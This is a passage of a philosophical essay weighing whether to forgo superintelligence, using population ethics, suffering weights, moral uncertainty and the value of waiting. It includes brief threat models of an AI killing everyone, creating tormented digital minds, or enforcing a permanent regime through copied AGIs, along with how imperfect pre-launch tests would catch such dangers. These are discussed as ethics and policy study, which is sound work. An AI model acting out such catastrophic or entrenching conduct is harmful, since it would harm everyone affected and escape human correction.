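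This reasoning works less well for superintelligence. Any particular digital mind will almost certainly never exist, so discounting its complaint in this way would leave almost nothing, even if trillions of other tormented minds were likely to exist. A rule leaves out what matters most if it treats near-certain suffering on that scale as a negligible risk merely because nobody knows who the victims will be.

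### Whether humanity's survival would still matter

The strong asymmetry might seem to imply that it wouldn't matter if humanity died out painlessly. The philosopher James Lenman accepts something close to this. He sees no reason to want as many white rhinos as possible alive at one time, and doubts that spreading the same number over more generations would be any better. Humanity will die out eventually, so he thinks it makes no difference, from an impartial point of view, whether this happens sooner or later.

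Frick disagrees because he thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, as languages, cultures and species are, not because more people would be happy. People who value a language try to keep it alive, but they don't need to want as many speakers as possible. He therefore thinks each generation has a moral reason to help humanity survive, though that reason could be overridden if future lives would be too bleak.

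This position suits a defender of forgoing superintelligence because it treats human extinction as a serious loss, but not the failure to fill a galaxy with people. Frick's argument adds a reason not to build superintelligence if it would probably kill everyone, but it also adds a reason to build it if it would help humanity survive much longer.

### The non-identity problem

In the 1980s Derek Parfit drew attention to a problem for any view on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Pummer illustrates it with climate policy. Suppose cutting carbon emissions would make everyone alive today slightly worse off and give people born more than two centuries from now much better lives. The policy would also change who is born, so none of those people would be the same individuals who would be born if we kept polluting. If we do keep polluting, the people born then will have lives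 worth living, and they would never have existed had we cut emissions. Our choice will not have made any of them worse off, yet most people think we should cut emissions.

A decision about superintelligence would also change who exists. Suppose humanity forgoes it, and someone born in 2280 dies painfully of a cancer that a superintelligence could have cured. That person would almost certainly never have been born if humanity had built one. On a narrow complaint-based view, they would have no complaint if their life was worth living overall. This view would remove most future suffering from *R*, the ordinary suffering that superintelligence would relieve, and so strengthen the case for forgoing it. But anyone who defends forgoing superintelligence this way would also have to excuse polluters, because their choices also change who is born.

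Pummer tries to solve the problem by considering the suffering inside each life, and not only whether the life is good overall. Suppose we can create Amy, with 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering, or Bobby, with 60 years of happiness and no suffering, or nobody. Amy's suffering is a reason not to create her. Her happiness justifies creating her if the alternative is to create nobody, but it can't justify choosing her over Bobby, who would be just as happy. So it is wrong to create Amy when we could create Bobby.

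On Pummer's solution, the cancer patient's suffering counts against forgoing superintelligence, even though the patient would not exist if it were built. The torment of digital minds likewise counts against building it. A defender who adopts this solution therefore can't use the asymmetry to avoid comparing how much suffering each future contains.

The solution doesn't cover a case where neither Amy nor Bobby would suffer, but she would have 40 happy years and he would have 60. The reasons that settle the previous case don't make it wrong to create Amy here, so people who think we should create Bobby need a further principle. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, looks for one explanation of both the asymmetry and non-identity, although Aaron had earlier argued that the case against there being a reason to create happy lives was weaker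 than it seemed.

### When the options form a circle

Suppose we can create nobody, create Amy with 40 happy years, or create the same Amy with 60. If adding a happy life leaves the world exactly as good as before, then creating nobody is exactly as good as creating Amy with either life. That would make the two lives equally good, which is clearly false. So where the table lists a "tie" under the strong asymmetry between the happy future and the one without superintelligence, it must mean only that neither is better, not that they are equally good.

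This problem is less damaging if the asymmetry concerns what we ought to do rather than how good outcomes are. We are free to create nobody, or to create Amy with 60 happy years, but if we create her we shouldn't give her only 40. Similarly, humanity might be free to forgo superintelligence but not to build it carelessly.

Other cases are more difficult. Pummer describes three options:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Carley |
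|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | never exists |
| B | never exists | 100 | 50 |
| C | 50 | never exists | 100 |

Bobby can complain about A, because he would be better off in B. Carley can complain about B, because she would be better off in C, and Amy can complain about C, because she would be better off in A. If we ought to avoid any option that gives someone such a complaint, all three are wrong. Pummer suggests several ways to avoid this conclusion, such as allowing whichever option is defeated by the smallest margin. Thomas proposes borrowing methods from voting theory, where a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

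These cycles don't arise when there are only two options, so they wouldn't arise if the only choice were between building superintelligence and never building it. But the real choice also includes pauses and many ways of building it, and different people would exist in each. Adding an option can then change which of the others is acceptable.

### The asymmetry when outcomes are uncertain

The outcome of building superintelligence is uncertain, so a theory that covers only choices with known outcomes can't settle whether to build it. Thomas proposes three principles that extend any theory of the asymmetry to uncertain choices. Roughly, the verdict shouldn't depend on the circumstances in which a person faces a given pair of outcomes, as long as the probability of facing that pair stays the same. It also shouldn't depend on which person faces the pair, or change if everyone involved has an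 exact counterpart with the same interests. Thomas shows that, given these principles, a theory's implications for choices with known outcomes determine its implications for uncertain ones.

In one version of his theory, we add up three things when comparing a larger population with a smaller one:

- The change in total well-being of people who will exist either way.
- The difference in well-being between people who exist in only one of the two futures, counting only as many from the larger group as there are in the smaller one.
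- The well-being of the extra people in the larger group, but only if it is negative.

When outcomes are uncertain, we use expected numbers and expected totals instead. Applying this to the futures in the earlier table gives a strikingly different result from the strong asymmetry's "any chance at all". If the chance of the miserable future is *p*, the average expected well-being of the 10^30 people is

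10 × (1 − *p*) − 10 × *p* = 10 − 20*p*.

As long as average welfare with superintelligence, 10 − 20*p*, is positive, the extra people count for nothing. Only 10^17 of the people who would live with superintelligence are compared with the 10^17 who would live on Earth without it, at an average of +5. Leaving aside people alive today, forgoing superintelligence is better when 10 − 20*p* is less than 5, or when *p* is above 25%. When *p* is above 50%, the average is negative, and all the extra people count heavily against building superintelligence.

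The threshold is so high because this version lets happiness offset misery in the average. If misery counted ten times as much, the average would be 10 − 110*p*, and forgoing superintelligence would be better once *p* was above about 4.5%. Even then, someone who accepts the asymmetry but puts the chance of vast suffering at 1% would need another reason to forgo it.

Thomas draws the more modest practical conclusion that many versions of the asymmetry support reducing the number of bad future lives and how bad they are, even if that leaves people alive today somewhat worse off. Forgoing superintelligence might do this, but so might research that makes superintelligence less likely to cause suffering.

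## How the argument fares under moral uncertainty and mixed views

Few people are completely confident in any one of the views compared above. Some hold a mixed view that gives weight to both preventing suffering and creating good lives. Others don't know which view is right but still have to decide.

### Break-even suffering weights

Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of leading to a vast happy future and a 1% chance of leading to an equally vast miserable one. Otherwise everyone dies and the universe stays empty, which scores zero. If the happy future is worth 1, building superintelligence is worth

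0.5 − *k* × 0.01,

where *k* is the suffering weight. Let forgoing superintelligence score zero as well, since even a billion years of life on Earth would be tiny beside either vast future. Forgoing is then better when *k* is above 50.

To vary the assumptions, let *h* be the chance of the happy future and *p* the chance of the miserable one, which is *s* times as large. Let *b* be the expected good in a world without superintelligence, as a fraction of the happy future, and *p₀* the chance of the same vast misery in that world. The break-even weight is

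(*h* − *b*) / (*s* × (*p* − *p₀*)),

as long as *p* is larger than *p₀*. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Suffering weight above which forgoing is better |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| The happy future has a 10% chance | 10 |
| The miserable future has a 5% chance | 10 |
| The miserable future has a 0.1% chance | 500 |
| The miserable future is ten times as large | 5 |
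| Vast misery has a 0.5% chance without superintelligence | 100 |
| Vast misery has a 0.9% chance without superintelligence | 500 |
| Vast misery has a 1% chance without superintelligence | No weight is high enough |
| A world without superintelligence has a tenth of the happy future's value | 40 |

Some of these changes tend to occur together. For example, if people might settle the galaxy anyway, both the expected good and the chance of misery could be half as high without superintelligence as with it. The break-even weight is then 0.25 / 0.005, which is still 50. The baseline changes this weight only if forgoing superintelligence alters the ratio of good to bad, not just the amount of both.

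Opinions about that ratio differ enormously. Althaus and Gloor, in their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, report that some well-known effective altruists privately expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. On that forecast, the break-even weight is a million. Althaus and Gloor agree that the ratio is above 1 and plausibly quite a bit higher, but think nobody has the evidence to justify a million. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures, so a typical future may be much less good than the average.

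A single weight may also be too simple, because people may weigh torture far more heavily than other suffering. Suppose someone gives ordinary suffering a weight of 2 and torture a weight of 1,000. If torture makes up a tenth of the suffering in the miserable future, the average weight is about 102, and forgoing superintelligence is the better choice in the original example. If torture makes up only a hundredth, the average is about 12, and building it is better.

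### Expected choiceworthiness

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss what to do when several moral views might be right. An option's choiceworthiness on a given view is how strong the reasons for choosing it would be if that view were true. When the views share a common scale, the philosophers recommend treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about the weather, by multiplying an option's choiceworthiness on each view by one's credence (degree of confidence) in that view, adding up the results, and choosing the option with the highest total.

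Suppose someone is 99% sure that happiness and suffering count equally, and gives the other 1% to a view with a suffering weight of 10,000. Using the original example, building superintelligence scores 0.49 on the equal view and −99.5 on the other, so its expected choiceworthiness is

0.99 × 0.49 − 0.01 × 99.5 = −0.51.

Forgoing superintelligence scores zero on both views, and it ranks above building it even though this person is 99% sure that building would be better. A credence of about 0.5% in the suffering-focused view is enough to produce this result.

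This result depends on how we compare units across the two views. The calculation gives happiness the same value on both views and treats suffering as worse on the suffering-focused one. We could instead treat suffering as equally bad on both and, on the suffering-focused view, value happiness only a ten-thousandth as much. That view would still rank every option as before, but building would score only −0.00995 on it, and forgoing would score higher overall only if one's credence in that view were above 98%.

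There is no accepted way to choose between these scales, and the right one may depend on why a person gives priority to suffering. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, find it plausible that nothing has positive value for its own sake. They seem to disagree with the total view more about happiness than about torture, which suggests the second scale. The first scale fits someone better if they think most people badly underestimate how terrible torture is.

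Even on the first scale, extreme views that favor happiness can cancel the result. Suppose the person in the example also has a little credence in a view on which happiness counts 10,000 times as much as suffering. Building scores about 5,000 on that view, so a credence of just over 0.01% is enough to make building the better choice again. It's difficult to be 99.99% sure that such a view is false, even though hardly anyone defends it.

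Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord found a similar effect in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017). When a choice affects enough possible people, someone who maximizes expected moral value will often choose as if the total view were true, even if they think it is probably wrong. Suppose a person has 1% credence in the total view and 99% in a view that counts only the eight billion people now alive. A settled galaxy cluster with 10^30 happy lives is then worth 10^28 lives in expectation, far more than anything at stake for those eight billion.

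Someone who uses this reasoning to reject person-affecting views can't easily dismiss suffering-focused ones. A view with a suffering weight of 10,000 also counts all 10^30 lives, and on the first scale its stakes are even higher than those of the total view. On a view where no amount of happiness can outweigh torture, the stakes are higher still. The method then has the same problem with tiny credences that expected value has with tiny probabilities.

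### Rescaling, voting and following one view

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest a different method, variance normalisation, for views that have no common scale. It rescales each view's scores so that they vary by the same amount across the available options. With only two options, the gap between their scores is then the same size on every view, so the option with more credence behind it wins.

A simpler rule is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true. This avoids comparing units of value across theories, but the result can depend on how a person divides up the theories. Under this rule, someone with 60% credence in weighting happiness and suffering equally and 40% in giving suffering more weight should build superintelligence. If they then divide the equal-weighting view into three versions with different accounts of happiness, each with 20%, the suffering-focused view becomes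 the most likely and they should forgo superintelligence.

| Method | Credence in the view with a weight of 10,000 needed to favour forgoing |
|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness, if the views agree about happiness | 0.5% |
| Expected choiceworthiness, if the views agree about suffering | 98% |
| Variance normalisation | 50% |
| Favourite theory, with only these two views | 50% |

In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each view in proportion to a person's credence in it, and they bargain before they vote. Althaus and Gloor think that suffering reduction would get many votes in such a parliament and that people should therefore devote significant resources to reducing suffering risks.

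Delegates might compromise on slower, more careful development. Suppose this would lower the chance of the happy future from 50% to 48%, and the chance of the miserable one from 1% to 0.1%. The equal view's score would fall only from 0.49 to 0.479, while the score on the view with a weight of 10,000 would improve from −99.5 to −9.52.

Bostrom suggested in 2009 that delegates should bargain as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. If 5% of them would vote to forgo superintelligence, the others would expect to lose 5% of 0.49, or about 0.025. They would lose only 0.011 from careful development, so they should offer it in exchange for those votes. Similarly, under variance normalisation, careful development wins when it is one of the options and the credence in the suffering-focused view is between about 2% and 91%.

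Many mixed views also favour the compromise of careful development. A person with a suffering weight of 100 would rather forgo superintelligence than build it quickly, but would prefer careful development to both. So would anyone whose weight is between about 2.2 and 480. A high suffering weight therefore supports forgoing superintelligence only if nobody can make it much safer, or if the weight is very high.

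### Toby Ord's objections to negative utilitarianism

How much credence a strongly suffering-focused view deserves depends on the objections to it. In his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Ord argues that all such views fail, with a separate objection to each kind.

He argues against strict negative utilitarianism by imagining a joyful utopia without any suffering that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving muzak and potatoes as people's only pleasures. A strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent to the loss. A lexical negative utilitarian would count the loss as bad, but would still accept it to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn, even if that person thought the scent was worth the prick.

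In *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022), Vinding replies that both examples begin in the utopia, so we see the alternative as a loss. He asks us to imagine that no world exists yet, and that we can create either one full of bliss or one where everyone is perfectly untroubled. Nobody in the untroubled world would miss the bliss, and he doesn't think choosing that world would clearly be wrong. This is a fair way to think about superintelligence, since the happy beings it might create don't exist yet. Many people would still choose the world of bliss, though, if it had no downside.

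On threshold views, no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Ord objects by imagining a long series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. If each pain is only finitely many times worse than the next, then agony is only finitely many times worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. Ord thinks defenders of a threshold can avoid this conclusion only by accepting a strange jump somewhere, such as between two almost identical pains. Vinding answers that Ord assumes we can measure badness in ordinary numbers and add them up, which these defenders deny. Denying this makes their view consistent, but it doesn't explain why agony differs so much from slightly milder pains.

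Ord thinks weighted views, which matter most for the break-even calculations, are incoherent. Happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what it means for suffering to count 50 times as much. If we measure both by their moral importance, a unit of each is equally important by definition. In a short video, Benthamite proposes building the happiest and the most miserable brains possible from the same number of particles, and using each as one unit. This gives the weight a meaning, but other definitions would give different weights, so people should agree on what they are measuring before they argue about whether the right figure is 50.

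Ord's main objection applies if we measure happiness and suffering by how much they affect a person's well-being. Suppose everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, as people do when they train for a race. If we weight suffering more than twice as heavily as happiness, this exchange is bad overall, even though everyone is better off.

This is a strong objection to using a high weight within a single life. A defender of forgoing superintelligence can avoid it by giving suffering extra weight only when one being suffers so that another can be happy. Karl Popper, whose remarks in the 1940s inspired modern negative utilitarianism, especially opposed such exchanges. Superintelligence would usually involve this kind of exchange, because the tormented beings would not be the same ones who were happy.

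Ord suspects that people who are drawn to these views really want to help whoever is worst off. He asks whether we would rather spare a very fortunate person minor suffering or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. If we choose the wretched person, we may care more about who needs help than about suffering as such. But wanting to help the worst off also supports giving extra weight to tormented digital minds, who would be among the worst-off beings ever.

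Knutsson (2016) complains that Ord makes strong claims without enough caveats and doesn't point readers to work that challenges them. One is that, to Ord's knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Vinding repeats Knutsson's list of academics, including Metzinger, who have supported it or a similar view. Many more philosophers accept some asymmetry between happiness and suffering without being utilitarians. Ord's objections are a good reason to have little credence in the strict and lexical views, but a much weaker reason to reject every suffering weight above 50.

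### Mogensen's argument from tortured lives

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold view from assumptions that many people find plausible. He concludes that some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many happy lives come with it. His two main assumptions are:

- Some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
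- Enough lives that are only just not worth living can outweigh any number of happy lives, however good those are.

He also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are consistent with one another, and that they don't depend on people the choice doesn't affect.

Suppose that a thousand slightly bad lives were at least as bad as one tortured life. Then two thousand would be at least as bad as two tortured lives, and ten trillion would be at least as bad as ten billion tortured lives. This contradicts the first assumption, and the same reasoning works for any number in place of a thousand. One tortured life must therefore be worse than any number of slightly bad ones. By the second assumption, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs all the happy lives, so a single tortured life, which is worse still, outweighs them too.

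Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept this conclusion, and he considers several ways to avoid it. Denying that we can rank every pair of populations helps very little. The argument would still show that some larger number of tortured lives, perhaps ten billion, outweighs any amount of happiness, and ten billion is only one in 10^18 of the 10^28 future people in an estimate he cites.

Rejecting one of the two main assumptions helps more. We could accept that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones, which many people find hard to believe. Or we could hold that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives can outweigh them. One such theory scores each life separately for deep goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and for more trivial ones, then compares the totals for deep goods first. A future with many deeply good lives could then be worth having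 even if it contained any number of mildly discontented digital minds.

People often support the threshold view with Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen thinks our sympathy for the citizens who leave comes from the fact that the city wrongs the child. If the child lived in a distant country and rescuing it would happen to destroy Omelas, he doesn't feel that the city's happiness would have to be sacrificed. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, Vinding objects that the child's suffering is mild compared with how bad suffering can get, so we can learn little from the example about the worst cases.

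Even someone who accepts Mogensen's conclusion needs another step to defend forgoing superintelligence. Some people will probably have tortured lives on Earth whether or not anyone builds it. To choose between the two futures, we have to compare how many such lives each is likely to contain, and Mogensen acknowledges that views like this are difficult to extend to cases involving risk.

### The world-destruction objection

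Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of his conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised a similar objection to negative utilitarianism in 1958. If the right act is always the one that leaves the least suffering, someone who could painlessly kill everyone apparently ought to do it, which almost everyone thinks would be terribly wrong.

Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that traditional utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, faces the same problem. If someone could kill everyone and replace them with beings with slightly more total well-being, a traditional utilitarian would have to approve, even if the victims lived in a paradise. He argues that killing to create more happiness is harder to excuse than killing to prevent suffering. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the critic Johan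 Gustafsson also grants that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against traditional utilitarianism.

The comparison is relevant to superintelligence because some people look forward to artificial successors. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who hopes that happier beings, including blissful robots, will replace humanity. Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind, and Knutsson knows of nothing by him that defends killing anyone. Knutsson's reply shows only that traditional utilitarianism is no better in this respect, so it doesn't help a negative utilitarian against someone who rejects both theories.

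Knutsson also doubts that killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. If only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering and might become more numerous. If an AI caused the extinction, it might then create a far larger number of suffering beings in space. Negative utilitarians also have strong practical reasons to cooperate with people who hold other values. These points make the objection less urgent, but someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong even if it did reduce suffering will want a better answer.

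Many suffering-focused views could count against building superintelligence without implying that anyone should end the world. Knutsson and Vinding point out that a view can prioritize suffering and also include rights, or rules against killing. They describe the philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson's principle that nobody may benefit people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so causes someone else's death or unbearable suffering. This principle forbids certain trade-offs but doesn't require anyone to minimize suffering.

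Mogensen's conclusion concerns how good outcomes are, not what people should do. As Vinding points out, it compares terrible lives only with happy ones, so we can still hold that murder or the frustration of people's wish to live is also very bad. Vinding also distinguishes violent extinction from a case where everybody freely decides not to have children, which he thinks most people would find far less bad.

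The objection doesn't apply directly to forgoing superintelligence, because people would live on. But it can count against a moral view used to defend that choice. Suppose a typical life contains ten units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If suffering counts 50 times as much as happiness, that life scores 10 − 50 = −40, so a person who applied this weight to everything would prefer a painless extinction to a future on Earth.

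The same person would still prefer a future on Earth to superintelligence if vastly more suffering were at stake in space. The objection therefore doesn't change how the view ranks those two futures, though it may lower our credence in the view. A defender who gives extra weight only to extreme suffering, or only to suffering imposed for someone else's benefit, can avoid much of this difficulty.

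### Moral trade

In a simple case of what Toby Ord calls moral trade, a vegetarian agrees to give money to a poverty charity if a meat-eater who cares about poverty gives up meat. Both think the trade makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

People who want a flourishing future and people who want to prevent suffering could make a similar agreement about superintelligence. The first group would accept slower development and more work on preventing the worst outcomes, and the second would stop campaigning for a permanent ban. Suppose that without an agreement there is a political fight over the ban, which has a 10% chance of succeeding, and that developers build superintelligence quickly if it fails. The table uses the earlier figures for careful development.

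| View | Value of a fight over a ban | Value of careful development |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 0.441 | 0.479 |
| Suffering weight of 10,000 | −89.6 | −9.5 |

With these figures, both sides do better with the agreement whenever the ban's chance of success is between about 2% and 90%. But the range depends on how much safer careful development is. If it lowers the chance of the miserable future only from 1% to 0.95%, people with the high suffering weight should prefer to fight for the ban once its chance of success exceeds about 5%.

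The two sides also have to trust each other. Developers might promise safety work and abandon it when a competitor catches up, or promise work they would have done anyway, in which case campaigners would have given up the ban for nothing. Outside inspectors could check whether developers keep their promises, but would find it much harder to tell what developers would have done without the agreement. Developers who never signed it could still build superintelligence as fast as they liked.

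People with suffering-focused values also need some bargaining power. If a campaign for a ban has no chance of succeeding, those who want a flourishing future have no reason to slow down in response to it. Some public support for a ban could therefore make a compromise more likely, even if most of the people negotiating it would prefer superintelligence to be built safely.

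## Whether irreversibility favours waiting or never building

If a superintelligence turned out to be cruel or careless, people might never be able to correct it. The argument for forgoing superintelligence relies on this in premise 4, that nobody can reverse the decision to build. But a permanent ban would also close off a choice, and someone who expects to know more in fifty years has a reason to avoid both building now and banning it permanently.

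### How superintelligence could settle the future for good

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the future as locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of possibilities is likely afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, if the first country to build a superintelligence gets to shape all later governments, its victory counts as lock-in even if those governments differ from one another.

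MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) summarizes how AGI could let a government make its constitution last forever. A government that dominates the world could train an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, put it in charge of robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in several places. The AGIs that do the daily work might drift from their original goals as they learn, so the government would restart the original AGI from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

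Exact copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. If ten sites each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in any year, and the other sites replace any missing copy, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. Over a billion years, the chance is still only about 1 in 100 billion. The calculation fails if a single cause can affect every site, such as an unnoticed flaw in the original.

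Regimes have also changed because rulers died, rivals defeated them or new inventions upset the balance of power. MacAskill thinks advanced technology could remove all of these causes. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind, he might have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later ruler could design citizens who sincerely approved of the regime, and would then not need to watch them. A single world power would have no rivals, and even several powers might never conquer one another if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Eventually there may also be nothing important left to invent.

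Rulers wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can be fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period, and that chance halves each period, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the chance stayed at 10% per period, the government would almost certainly fall eventually.

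Nobody can test a prediction about millions of years. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a Cold Takes post, names lock-in as one of the weakest points in the blog's own argument that this century might be the most important in history, and calls the earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill accepts that civilization has always been in flux, but points out that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles. The comparison shows only that constant change can end.

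MacAskill's own estimate is more moderate than his examples. He expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humans. This could mean a one-in-three chance that everything is settled, or a partial narrowing that is certain to happen. Either way, he expects much to remain open, so premise 4 is plausible but not certain.

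Lock-in could also prevent suffering. If the world permanently outlawed the torture of digital minds, people worried about suffering wouldn't want the ban to be reversible. Irreversibility makes bad outcomes worse and good outcomes better, so on its own it doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for decisions that permanently change the natural environment. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still build a dam there next year. If it builds the dam and then finds that the valley was the last home of a species, it can't undo the loss.

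The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. Suppose building it now would yield 100 units of value with a probability of 95% and −1,000 units with a probability of 5%. The expected value is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

If people instead wait until they know which outcome they would get, they can build in the good case and refuse in the bad one. Say that the delay reduces the benefit by a fifth, partly because people die in the meantime. Waiting is then worth

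0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 0 = 76.

Never building is worth 0. Waiting is better than building now because it avoids an expected loss of 50 units and gives up only 19 units of expected benefit. Never building avoids the same loss but gives up all of the expected benefit.

Now suppose the bad outcome consists of suffering, and multiply it by a suffering weight *k*. Building now is worth 95 − 50*k*, which is negative once *k* is above 1.9. Someone with a higher weight would rather never build than build now. But waiting is still worth 76 to that person, who can refuse to build after learning that the outcome would be bad. A high suffering weight therefore supports never building only if waiting can't reliably reveal the danger.

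Suppose people who wait have a chance *m* of missing the danger, and never mistake a safe system for a dangerous one. If they build whenever they find no danger, waiting is worth 76 − 50*k* × *m*.

| Chance that waiting reveals the danger | Best choice when *k* is 1, and its value | Suffering weight above which never building is best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Wait, 76 | No weight is high enough |
| 99% | Wait, 75.5 | 152 |
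| 90% | Wait, 71 | 15.2 |
| 50% | Wait, 51 | 3.0 |
| 0% | Build now, 45 | 1.9 |

Someone with a suffering weight of 100 should therefore wait if people will eventually be able to detect 99% of dangers, but should never build superintelligence if they will only ever be able to detect 90%.

Bostrom includes imperfect tests in one of his models of when to launch superintelligence. When developers first have a system they could deploy, they don't know whether its chance of killing everyone is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they consider all seven equally likely. They test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to continue the safety work if it keeps failing. Unless the initial risk is high, developers who follow this policy usually launch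 within a year or two.

Developers learn a lot about large risks from tests like these. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, one pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second would lower it to about 12%. Developers learn much less about a small risk of vast suffering. Suppose a similar test for suffering exists, and developers think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A system with a 5% risk would still pass 95% of the time. After ten passes in a row, developers should still think there is about a 40% chance that the risk is 5%.

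People could also learn without building a superintelligence. A better theory of consciousness would help them judge which digital minds can suffer, and experiments with weaker AI systems could show how often threats between them escalate. But no test can run for a million years, and some dangers might appear only when two superintelligences meet. People who think these dangers make up most of the risk have reason to expect results nearer the bottom of the table.

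### Whether people could still lift a ban

The example assumes that people who wait will be free to build later. If there is a chance *z* that they never will be, waiting is worth 76 × (1 − *z*) when it reveals every danger. With a suffering weight of 1, building now is then better once *z* is above about 41%. With a weight above 1.9, waiting is better however likely it is to become permanent, because building now is worse than never building.

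There are precedents for both pausing a technology and giving it up. Biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, and resumed them once they had safety guidelines. But Germany announced a three-month moratorium on part of its nuclear policy after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and went on to close all its nuclear plants. Bans on human cloning also have no obvious end.

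Bostrom warns that a brief AI moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". Governments might keep extending it without ever voting to make it permanent. He compares them to a swimmer who means to get into the cold water, but not just yet. This could happen even if everyone is consistent. If healthy middle-aged people always make the decision, each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then the next generation will prefer the same. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay in a world with many developers, but a single international authority could put off the launch indefinitely.

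How likely a pause is to become permanent depends on who imposes it. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on extra safety work, because that pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. But he notes that any current lead is only a few months. A worldwide prohibition could last much longer, but if it worked, nobody would be continuing the research, and the ban might become hard to end.

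Some supporters of a ban want it to end one day. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. A treaty could expire automatically unless governments renewed it. This would make a permanent ban less likely, but a government that wanted to race to superintelligence could end the ban by refusing to renew it.

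### What enforcement might lock in

Enforcing a ban could also do lasting harm. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes several people who fear this. Matthew Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would probably fail in the long run without a worldwide police state. Belrose thinks the global government needed to enforce a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

The falling cost of computing illustrates their worry. Suppose a ban makes computer chips ten times as expensive, but the price of a given amount of computing still halves every two and a half years, roughly as it has before. The price would return to its old level in about eight years. If researchers also halve the amount of computing needed every nine months, the delay shrinks to less than two years. A ban lasting centuries would therefore need controls on research and ordinary computers as well as on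 chips.

One reply is that enforcement tools could improve too. Narrow AI might help inspectors find forbidden projects without reading everyone's messages, and the ban could hold as long as such tools improved faster than the methods for evading it. This is possible, but the tools would have to keep improving faster for as long as the ban lasted.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies with cases in which bans or crushing regulation stopped one industry while the rest of society went on advancing. The United States completed no nuclear power plant begun after 1978 until 2023, without becoming a police state. This is good evidence that a technology can stall for decades under ordinary government, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nuclear plants are huge and easy to find, and other countries could keep building them. The example also supports Bostrom's worry,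 since the halt lasted for decades although nobody had decided on a permanent ban.

The two-period example shows how much the danger of tyranny matters. Suppose enforcing the delay has a 5% chance of producing a lasting tyranny, which prevents people from ever building superintelligence and is worth −100. With a suffering weight of 1, waiting falls from 76 to

0.95 × 76 − 0.05 × 100 = 67.2,

which is still better than building now. But if the tyranny were as bad as the worst outcome of superintelligence, at −1,000, waiting would be worth only 22.2. A higher suffering weight wouldn't help, because it would count equally against the tyranny and against superintelligence. The smaller figure seems more realistic if humanity stays on Earth, since a tyrant there would rule far fewer beings than a superintelligence could create.

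A ban on superintelligence would deny tyrants some of the best means of staying in power only if it also covered uploads and human-level AGI, since weaker AI might be enough to keep a dictatorship going. The danger grows if governments exempt themselves. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a coup becomes easier. People who favour forgoing superintelligence therefore have good reason to insist that the ban apply to whoever enforces it.

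### Whether later generations would choose well

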